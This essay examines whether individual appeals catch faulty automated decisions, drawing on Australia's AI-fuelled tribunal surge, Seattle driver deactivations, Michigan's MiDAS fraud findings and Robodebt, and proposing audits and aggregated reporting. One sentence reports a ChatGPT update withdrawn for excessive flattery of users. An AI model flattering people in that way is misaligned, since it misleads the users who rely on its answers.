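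The ruling also contains evidence that many of these disputes did not need a hearing. In 2023 and 2024, only 14.2 percent of the agency's decisions to cut or end benefits were affirmed, and even when a judge ruled on the merits, fewer than 40 percent were. So many cases ended without a ruling on the merits, and some of the people in them may have given up. But an agency that loses more than 60 percent of the cases it argues could save a lot of hearing time by checking its decisions first.

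Claimants elsewhere may not be able to enforce a deadline at all. In May 2026, the federal district court in Alaska accepted that the state was processing food stamp cases unlawfully slowly but held that recipients could not enforce the law themselves, and it lifted an order that had been in place since January 2025. *Advocates Appeal in Alaska SNAP Delay Lawsuit* (Fowler, 2026) gives this account from lawyers for the recipients, who have appealed.

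### Claims written with AI

Language models can now help people overcome some obstacles to appealing, and tribunals are getting busier. The clearest figures come from Australia's employment tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. It received a little over 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25, according to the business news site Dynamic Business. The Nightly's *AI-fuelled surge in unfair dismissal, other claims ‘placing strain’ on Fair Work* reports that it received 44,039 in the first ten months of 2025–26, a pace of about 53,000 a year.

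The commission's president, Adam Hatcher, says growing use of AI is the "only reasonable inference" from these figures, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. When he tried ChatGPT, it wrote an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement in under ten minutes. Dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the job market, but stopped doing so at about the time these tools became popular, according to the Fair Work Commission's *President's statement publication of exposure draft Gen AI guidance note*. *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?*, a briefing by the law firm HFW, reports that Hatcher said the growth is in traditional claims such as unfair dismissal, in answer to the suggestion that it comes from recent laws letting the commission hear more kinds of dispute.

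AI probably explains part of the increase, but how much is uncertain. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports early results from the commission's own research, which suggest that 40 to 50 percent of people with dismissal claims use AI to prepare them. If the workload has grown by 70 percent, about 41 percent of today's claims are extra (0.7 ÷ 1.7). AI users could account for the whole increase only if almost none of them would have filed without it. That is unlikely, because some people who would once have written their own application now ask a chatbot to do it. The largest jump also came in 2023–24, when the tools were weaker.

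British judges are similarly worried about AI. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* reports that employment claims there rose 39 percent in a year and that the backlog of individual claims grew 55 percent to 64,000 by March. But judges call the evidence that AI is responsible anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). By June, about 70,000 individual claims were open.

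Few wrongly treated people appeal, so more claims are not necessarily a bad sign. Hatcher said it is a win for access to justice when a tool can tell a dismissed worker within minutes that the commission exists, what they must prove and that they have 21 days to apply. He also warned that AI can give hopeless cases a "sheen of legal plausibility," according to Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims*. AI helped one worker win a landmark case but cost another worker $1,230, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*.

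A chatbot is most useful for finding the right office, meeting the deadline and organizing what the person already knows. It cannot supply facts missing from the notice. If a company says only that a driver violated its "community guidelines," the chatbot's response will be based on a guess at the accusation, and may run to several pages that answer the wrong one and that someone at the tribunal has to read. Since October 20, 2026, people who use AI to prepare documents for the Fair Work Commission have had to say so, check the contents, and confirm that witness statements reflect what the witness knows. These rules may reduce invented evidence, but they do not increase the number of people available to hear cases.

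### Cheaper ways to decide appeals

A small shortage of staff can produce long waits. If an office receives 5,500 appeals a month and decides 5,000, its backlog grows by 500 a month and reaches 12,000 after two years, which adds 2.4 months to everyone's wait. If the office could settle a tenth of new appeals without a hearing, only 4,950 a month would need one, and the backlog would shrink by 50 a month.

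The price of a hearing is harder to establish. Seattle's ordinance split the cost of arbitration equally between the company and the drivers' center, or charged it all to the company if the center did not represent the driver, but it did not give an amount. The state's funding for representation offers a rough guide. Since July 2024, Washington has charged 15 cents per trip to support the drivers' center. At the 24 million trips that the two largest companies provided in Seattle in 2018, the fee would raise $3.6 million a year. If the center represented drivers at its 2021 rate of about 960 a year, that would be at most $3,800 per driver, because the money also has to pay for outreach and other services.

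**Rapid document checks** are the easiest way to save time on appeals. An employee with access to the mechanic's records could have resolved the Seattle couple's case with a phone call. A company could have someone examine every disputed license, inspection form or name change within two working days, and let the driver work as soon as the document proves valid. Benefits offices could do the same when the dispute is about a pay stub or an address. A quick check is a poor way to decide whether a passenger is lying, so it should be enough to reinstate a driver but not to reject an appeal permanently.

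Tiered review reserves the most expensive procedure for the hardest cases. Under Washington's statute, the company has 30 days to explain a deactivation once the union asks. If the driver contests the explanation, the two sides have another 30 days to settle before a panel hears the case. Uber agreed to answer requests for information within two weeks, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement*.

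Settling appeals without a full hearing could save a lot of time. Suppose an office has 1,000 appeals. A 15-minute document check settles 400 of them, a two-hour informal review settles half of the other 600, and the remaining 300 each need a ten-hour full hearing.

| Stage (invented figures) | Appeals | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 1,000 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Informal review | 600 | 2 | 1,200 |
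| Full hearing | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| All three stages | | | 4,450 |
| Full hearings for everyone | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

But a tiered system can also save money by exhausting people until they drop their appeals. Many British disability claimants stop after the first review, including some who would probably have won at a tribunal. If 100 of the 300 people who need a hearing gave up, the office would save another 1,000 hours and look more efficient. The office can avoid this by automatically sending every unresolved case to the next stage unless the person asks to stop.

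**Deadline rules** decide what happens when an agency or company is late. Seattle's ordinance had a moderate rule: if a company skipped the informal stage, the panel had to presume that the deactivation was unwarranted unless the company produced clear and convincing evidence. This made it easier for the driver to win, but the driver still had to wait for a decision. Under the ordinance's schedule, a case could go from the driver's challenge to a decision in about 47 days, but the median wait for successful drivers was more than twice that.

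Automatic reinstatement would be stronger. If the company missed its deadline, the driver could work again until someone decided the case. A benefits office that missed its deadline would have to resume payments. Letting a driver work carries little risk when the dispute is over a document or a low rating, but after an alleged assault, a passenger could be hurt because the company was late. In such serious cases the company could instead owe the driver a daily sum, such as Seattle's $200, while the account stayed closed. That would protect passengers and still give an innocent driver money to live on.

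If AI makes it nearly free to file an appeal, thousands of weak appeals could overload a public agency, causing it to miss its deadlines and have to pay everyone. A legislature can reduce this risk by tying the budget for hearings to the number of appeals, as Washington's trip fee ties the center's income to the number of rides. Before hearings, the agency can also withdraw decisions it is likely to lose.

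## Whether individual appeals expose a faulty system

An agency that withdraws the decisions it expects to lose saves hearing time but may hide a fault. The claimant gets the money back, no judge explains what went wrong, and the software keeps making the same mistake. Appeals work as oversight only if they lead to a change in the system.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision leads to an appeal | The notice goes to an old address |
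| The appeal leads to a reversal with a reason | The agency settles, or the judge corrects a figure without asking where it came from |
| Someone counts the reversals and compares the reasons | Each judge sees only their own cases |
| The agency changes or stops the system | It disagrees, has no replacement, or earns money from the errors |

Claimants and judges can complete the first two steps, but neither is responsible for the last two. Even an agency that knows about a fault may be slow to act. Tennessee took months to fix known errors in its Medicaid software, and Idaho still had no replacement budget tool nine years after its settlement. Two much larger failures, in Michigan and Australia, continued after the governments there had begun losing appeals.

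### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two didn't match. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS determined that they had lied. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same determination, even if the claimant indicated that the error was unintentional. The program could not determine intent, according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. After determining that a claimant had lied, MiDAS demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. If nobody appealed within 30 days, it seized tax refunds and wages.

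The wage comparison was also unreliable. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week, and the agency sometimes spread the quarterly figure evenly across the weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost their job would seem to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks when they truthfully reported no earnings.

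Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she did not answer. MiDAS treated her failure to respond as proof of fraud, and in 2015 the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits, as many people would.

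Judges affirmed only 8 percent of the fraud findings that claimants appealed and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Deb Fragel, who helped claimants at hearings, told the station that the audit confirmed what advocates had been telling the agency "the whole time."

The auditors published that figure in February 2016, six months after the agency had turned off automatic fraud findings. The backlog of appeals of all kinds had peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. Until the audit, the advocates could describe the cases they had won and lost but had no published total to cite.

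Warnings also came from inside the agency. Stephen Geskey, who headed its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice went "unheeded," according to the court's later ruling, also titled *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said she had not known of any problems, though she eventually shut off the automatic findings because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. In September 2015 the US Labor Department warned her that an automated system was not allowed to make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

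The agency also had a financial reason to leave the system alone. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). This growth does not prove that anyone kept MiDAS running for the money. Kohl, a law professor who represented some of the accused, argues in the case study *Automated Stategraft* that the state knew what the program was doing and did nothing to stop it.

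### What the 93 percent figure covers

The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings and reversed 20,965, or 93 percent (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The Associated Press reported in May 2017 that this rate covers only cases the computer handled alone, though people often quote it as the error rate of the whole system, as Kohl does for more than 60,000 findings. The agency then reviewed every unappealed finding from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017).

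| Findings that nobody appealed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the computer, then passed to staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% |

The first batch seems to have had a higher error rate than the rest. If all 22,427 of its cases are among the 40,195 and their results stood, the agency reversed about 74 percent of the others. Staff made fewer mistakes than the computer but still made many, perhaps because they could use the same rules. The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report on the staff cases, says that 72 percent of the reversals involved averaged wages.

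Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS was therefore wrong about fraud much more often than about overpayment. The difference mattered a lot to claimants because the penalty for fraud could be four times the debt.

Because of this review, Michigan is one of the few places where we can estimate how many errors appeals corrected. Appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases. If 92 percent of those findings were wrong, as the audit suggests, appeals corrected about 4,600 errors. The review found another 44,100, so appeals corrected roughly 9 percent of the total. The true share could be lower, because the 92 percent includes cases that judges only modified or sent back.

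### How the lawsuits ended

Class actions and federal pressure helped people who had never appealed. The Associated Press (2017) reported that in January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that stopped the state from collecting on the fraud findings until staff had reviewed each one. By August the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. The legislature also barred fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified.

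Cahoo's own lawsuit achieved less. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let it proceed because people had a clearly established right to a hearing before losing their benefits, according to Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The trial judge then refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of a class. Four people remained in the appeal, and none had been receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune from their claims because no earlier case clearly covered people in that situation, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The court did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices had violated due process.

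In a separate class action in state court, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held in July 2022 that the plaintiffs could seek money from the state for violating its constitution. The parties settled for $20 million that October, according to the State of Michigan (2022), and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people shared the money, which is an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would get back more than they had lost.

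Many others got nothing from the settlement. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state first took money on or after March 9, 2015, 17 months after MiDAS began running. The people this excluded had the least chance of knowing that their case was part of a pattern. Kohl adds that the agency still treats a finding as final if the person missed the 30-day deadline, even if the notice never arrived, and that some people were still losing wages years later.

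### Robodebt and the unpublished rulings

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of averaging. From 2015, the government compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the income welfare recipients had reported every two weeks. If the totals disagreed and the person could not supply payslips or bank records, sometimes from years earlier, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for each two-week period.

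Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (These rates are invented.) They earned nothing while claiming, so they were entitled to the full A$6,500. Averaging their earnings over the year gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which cuts each payment by A$450 and creates a false debt of A$5,850.

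The law required the government to use what people had earned in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned about this in 2014, before the scheme began. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that average earnings could not prove a debt. He ruled the same way in four more cases that year, and the government did not reappoint him when his term ended in September.

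The government did not appeal Carney's rulings, but it kept averaging. An appeal would have moved the question to the tribunal's second level, which published its decisions. The first level did not publish its welfare decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers had no ordinary way to find Carney's reasoning. The government could comply with each ruling by recalculating one person's debt while sending the same kind of demand to thousands of others.

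The government also avoided an early court ruling. When Madeleine Masterton sued over her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government recalculated it to zero, which left nothing for the judge to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund of about A$1,700 the government had seized, brought a second case. On November 27, 2019, 32 months after Carney's first ruling, the government conceded that her debt was not valid, and the court made orders to that effect. The government had announced a few days earlier that it would stop relying on averages alone.

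An agency has some excuse for not rebuilding a national program after one ruling at the lowest level, since such rulings do not bind anyone else and tribunal members can disagree. But it can appeal a ruling it thinks is wrong, and it has no reason to apply a ruling to only one person if it agrees with it. The question stayed unsettled for more than two years because the agency neither appealed such rulings nor applied them more widely.

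Once the government accepted the ruling, it found the other cases quickly. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A class action settlement added A$112 million. The judge who approved it in 2021 found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." New evidence from the inquiry helped reopen the compensation claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

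The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency systematically review the tribunal's decisions, and that the tribunal publish first-level decisions with wider legal or policy significance. A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024, and its founding statute requires it to publish significant decisions.

### Appeals and random audits as detectors

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 adverse decisions and 30 percent of them are wrong. It picks 400 at random and has independent staff check them. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

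√(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

The estimate will be within 4.5 percentage points of the true rate about 95 times in 100. The agency learns much less from appeals. If appeals correct 12 percent of its errors, as in the earlier example, they overturn 360 of the 3,000 wrong decisions. Assuming every reversal was correct, the agency then knows that at least 3.6 percent of its decisions were wrong, but not how much higher the true rate might be.

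A much smaller audit would have been enough in Michigan. With an error rate of 70 percent, about 21 of 30 randomly sampled fraud findings would have been wrong. The margin of error would have been about 16 points, so the agency could have been confident that most of its findings were wrong. It could have run this audit within weeks of the launch.

The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that appeals are a poor way to keep a mass welfare program accurate, partly because so few people bring them. He wrote that agencies need quality control that includes statistical sampling.

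But an audit can miss a fault if its reviewers apply the wrong standard. If Australian auditors had checked only whether staff followed the Robodebt procedure, they would have marked every correctly averaged debt as correct. Carney found the fault because a claimant's appeal required him to ask what the law allowed. Reviewers may also have a reason to be lenient. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), studied a US veterans' appeals board that rechecked a random 5 percent of its draft decisions. The rechecked decisions fared no better in later appeals. The researchers concluded that the program was designed to produce a high accuracy score, which conflicted with finding errors.

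Random samples also tend to miss rare faults, such as overlooked eligibility categories like those in Tennessee. If a programming error affects one claimant in 1,000, a sample of 400 has a 67 percent chance of including no one affected (0.999⁴⁰⁰). In a program with 50,000 claimants, the error affects 50 people. If five of them appeal and someone compares their files, the pattern may be obvious.

| Question | Appeals | Random audit |
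|---|---|---|
| How common are errors? | Only a minimum | A close estimate |
| Is the rule itself lawful? | Yes, if someone raises it | Only if the reviewers ask |
| Is there a rare fault in one group? | Possibly, if several people appeal | Often missed |
| How soon does evidence arrive? | After notices, deadlines and hearings | As soon as staff can check the files |

### Connecting reversals to repairs

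Several proposals would connect the two methods. The simplest is to publish the number of reversals, broken down by reason, type of decision and software version, along with the total number of decisions. The figures need to include settled and withdrawn cases, or an agency could improve its record by conceding every case it was about to lose.

A second proposal is a duty to fix similar cases. When a tribunal finds a fault that does not depend on the individual's circumstances, the agency would have to search its records for everyone the fault affected, and either correct their cases or appeal the ruling within a fixed time. Software makes this search easier than it was with paper files. Australia could identify debts calculated from averages, and Michigan could have searched for fraud findings against claimants who had not answered the questionnaire. The duty also has to include locating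 the people affected. When Michigan re-examined the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff in Cahoo's lawsuit, it mailed the result to an undeliverable address.

**Suspension triggers** would stop the automated part of a system when errors pass a set level. Because the reversal rate depends on who appeals, it is better to use a high rate to trigger an audit, and to suspend the system only if the audit finds too many errors. For example, an agency that loses more than half of 100 appeals might have to check 400 random cases, and suspend the software if the sample shows, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, that more than 10 percent of decisions are wrong. That would take about 54 wrong decisions in the sample.

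If the agency stops the software, people who do not qualify may be paid for longer. The agency can limit this by letting staff decide urgent cases and by auditing quickly. Fixing the trigger for stopping the software in advance would also have spared officials such as Moffett-Massey from having to judge whether systems they were responsible for had failed.

### Finding a pattern in individual reports

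People can notice a problem without filing an appeal, and their complaints may be useful even if an appeal would fail. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a standing system for collecting such complaints about one piece of software. Anyone the software affects can send a report, and an administrator combines the reports over time and commits to acting on certain patterns. The administrator can be the software's owner, an organization that uses it, or an outsider such as a government body or charity.

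They distinguish this from databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news stories about many different systems, and from bug bounties, which tend to fix one report at a time. Public complaints already work this way when a problem attracts enough attention. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update about a week after users began posting examples of its excessive flattery. But complaints about a fault that affects a few hundred disabled people are unlikely to spread on social media.

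*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical method for finding groups that a system harms more than others. The method compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone subject to the system. If 20 percent of a welfare agency's debts use averaged income but 50 percent of complaints concern those debts, the group is overrepresented by a factor of 2.5.

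That could mean more errors, or only that these people complain more readily. The method deals with this by assuming a limit on the difference. If β is the factor by which the group is overrepresented, and its members file at most *b* times as many reports per error as the average person, then

group's error rate ÷ average error rate ≥ β ÷ b

If *b* is 1.5, averaged debts are wrong at least 2.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.67 times as often as debts in general. An agency cannot tell from the reports alone whether 1.5 is the right limit, but it could estimate the limit by auditing some cases from each group and checking how many of the people with wrong decisions had complained.

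The method checks for a pattern after every new report instead of waiting for a fixed number. Repeating ordinary statistical tests that often would raise too many false alarms, so the method uses a stricter threshold that limits the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group. The researchers tried it on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the settings, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, which would have been between February 22 and April 20, 2021. This was a favorable test because the researchers already knew which side effect to look for.

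The comparison finds unequal harm, so it can miss a system that treats everyone badly. If MiDAS had wrongly accused 85 percent of people in every age group and region, no group would have stood out. Detecting such a system would take an audit or a comparison with cases people had decided without the software.

### What Seattle's reports can show

Seattle's law on delivery and other app-based workers has the most detailed reporting duty for platforms described so far. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *Reporting Guide for Network Companies* (2025) requires companies to submit weekly counts of deactivations, reinstatements and challenges each quarter. Companies must also count the deactivations that workers did not challenge within the 90-day limit, a number that few other records of automated decisions include.

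Suppose a company reports 1,000 resolved deactivations. Workers challenged 150 of them, and the company reinstated 60 of those workers. The reversal rate is 40 percent of challenges, while the known errors are 6 percent of all deactivations. Most of the uncertainty lies in the 850 unchallenged cases, so the city could draw its audit sample from those. It would also need to take into account that the company, rather than a neutral panel, decided the 150 challenges.

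Under these definitions, blocking a worker to recheck their identity or documents counts as a deactivation, so a company cannot leave failed face scans out of its reports by calling them temporary. Companies must report how long deactivations last in categories such as customer ratings, background checks, alleged egregious misconduct and missing documents. They must also submit each deactivation policy with the dates when it changed. If deactivations for missing documents triple in the week a new policy starts, the city has good reason to ask why.

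The reports have gaps that would make a software fault hard to find. Companies do not have to state whether software made or suggested a decision, or which version they used. A new fraud model could double the number of deactivations without any change to the written policy. The weekly reinstatement count is not broken down by reason, so the city cannot use it to tell whether workers win document cases more often than misconduct cases.

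The data are also not quite enough for the method of Dai and colleagues. The city learns how many workers speak each language and live in each neighborhood, which provides the baseline. But companies do not break down deactivations or challenges by language or neighborhood, so the city cannot tell from these reports whether one group is overrepresented. Adding those breakdowns would fix this, as long as the city withheld figures for very small groups from anything it published.

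The Seattle Office of Labor Standards can demand more detailed sample data to verify a company's quarterly totals, but this doesn't check whether the company deactivated the right people.

### An individual right beside systemic regulation

If audits measure errors better than individual appeals do, lawmakers could rely on audits and leave out appeals. American proposals for regulating AI have mostly favored audits and impact assessments. The law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in 2021 that the law should provide for both audits and appeals, as European law does. They think the values behind due process can justify a right to contest AI decisions even when a private company makes them.

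Audits and individual appeals serve different purposes. A platform whose deactivations are 98 percent accurate might pass any reasonable audit, but if it deactivates 10,000 people, 200 of them have wrongly lost their work. An audit of 400 of those deactivations would be expected to find eight of the wrongful ones, so the other people affected need a way to come forward themselves.

Kaminski and Urban also ask how a right to contest can work when private companies make huge numbers of decisions quickly. They compare existing schemes, including two American laws that differ in whether people bear the loss while they contest it. Under the Fair Credit Billing Act, a cardholder who disputes a charge in writing can withhold that amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within 90 days. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website that gets a copyright complaint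 normally removes the material first. The person who posted it can object, but then usually waits at least ten business days to have it restored.

Critics of individual rights argue that they give the most work to the people with the least time and money. Edwards and Veale warn in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation can create a false sense of control, because most people lack the time and expertise to use it. Landau and colleagues note that even ordinary appeals can require confusing paperwork and time away from work or family care, and that free legal services have very limited capacity. The Michigan figures support this criticism, since appeals left about nine in ten of the wrong fraud findings in place.

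Another criticism is that safeguards can make a bad system look acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that human review can legitimize faulty software while shifting the blame to frontline staff. It calls for agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The same concern applies to appeals. When the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to the two Michigan supervisors, it relied partly on the state's several levels of appeal, although many of the people accused through MiDAS had learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal.

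Removing the right to appeal would not have helped those people and would have prevented Carney's rulings. A better response is to require evidence from agencies that cite their appeals process as a safeguard, such as how many people received the notice, how many appealed, and what a random check of the remaining cases found. Michigan would have failed that test in 2014, when it could still have prevented most of the false accusations.
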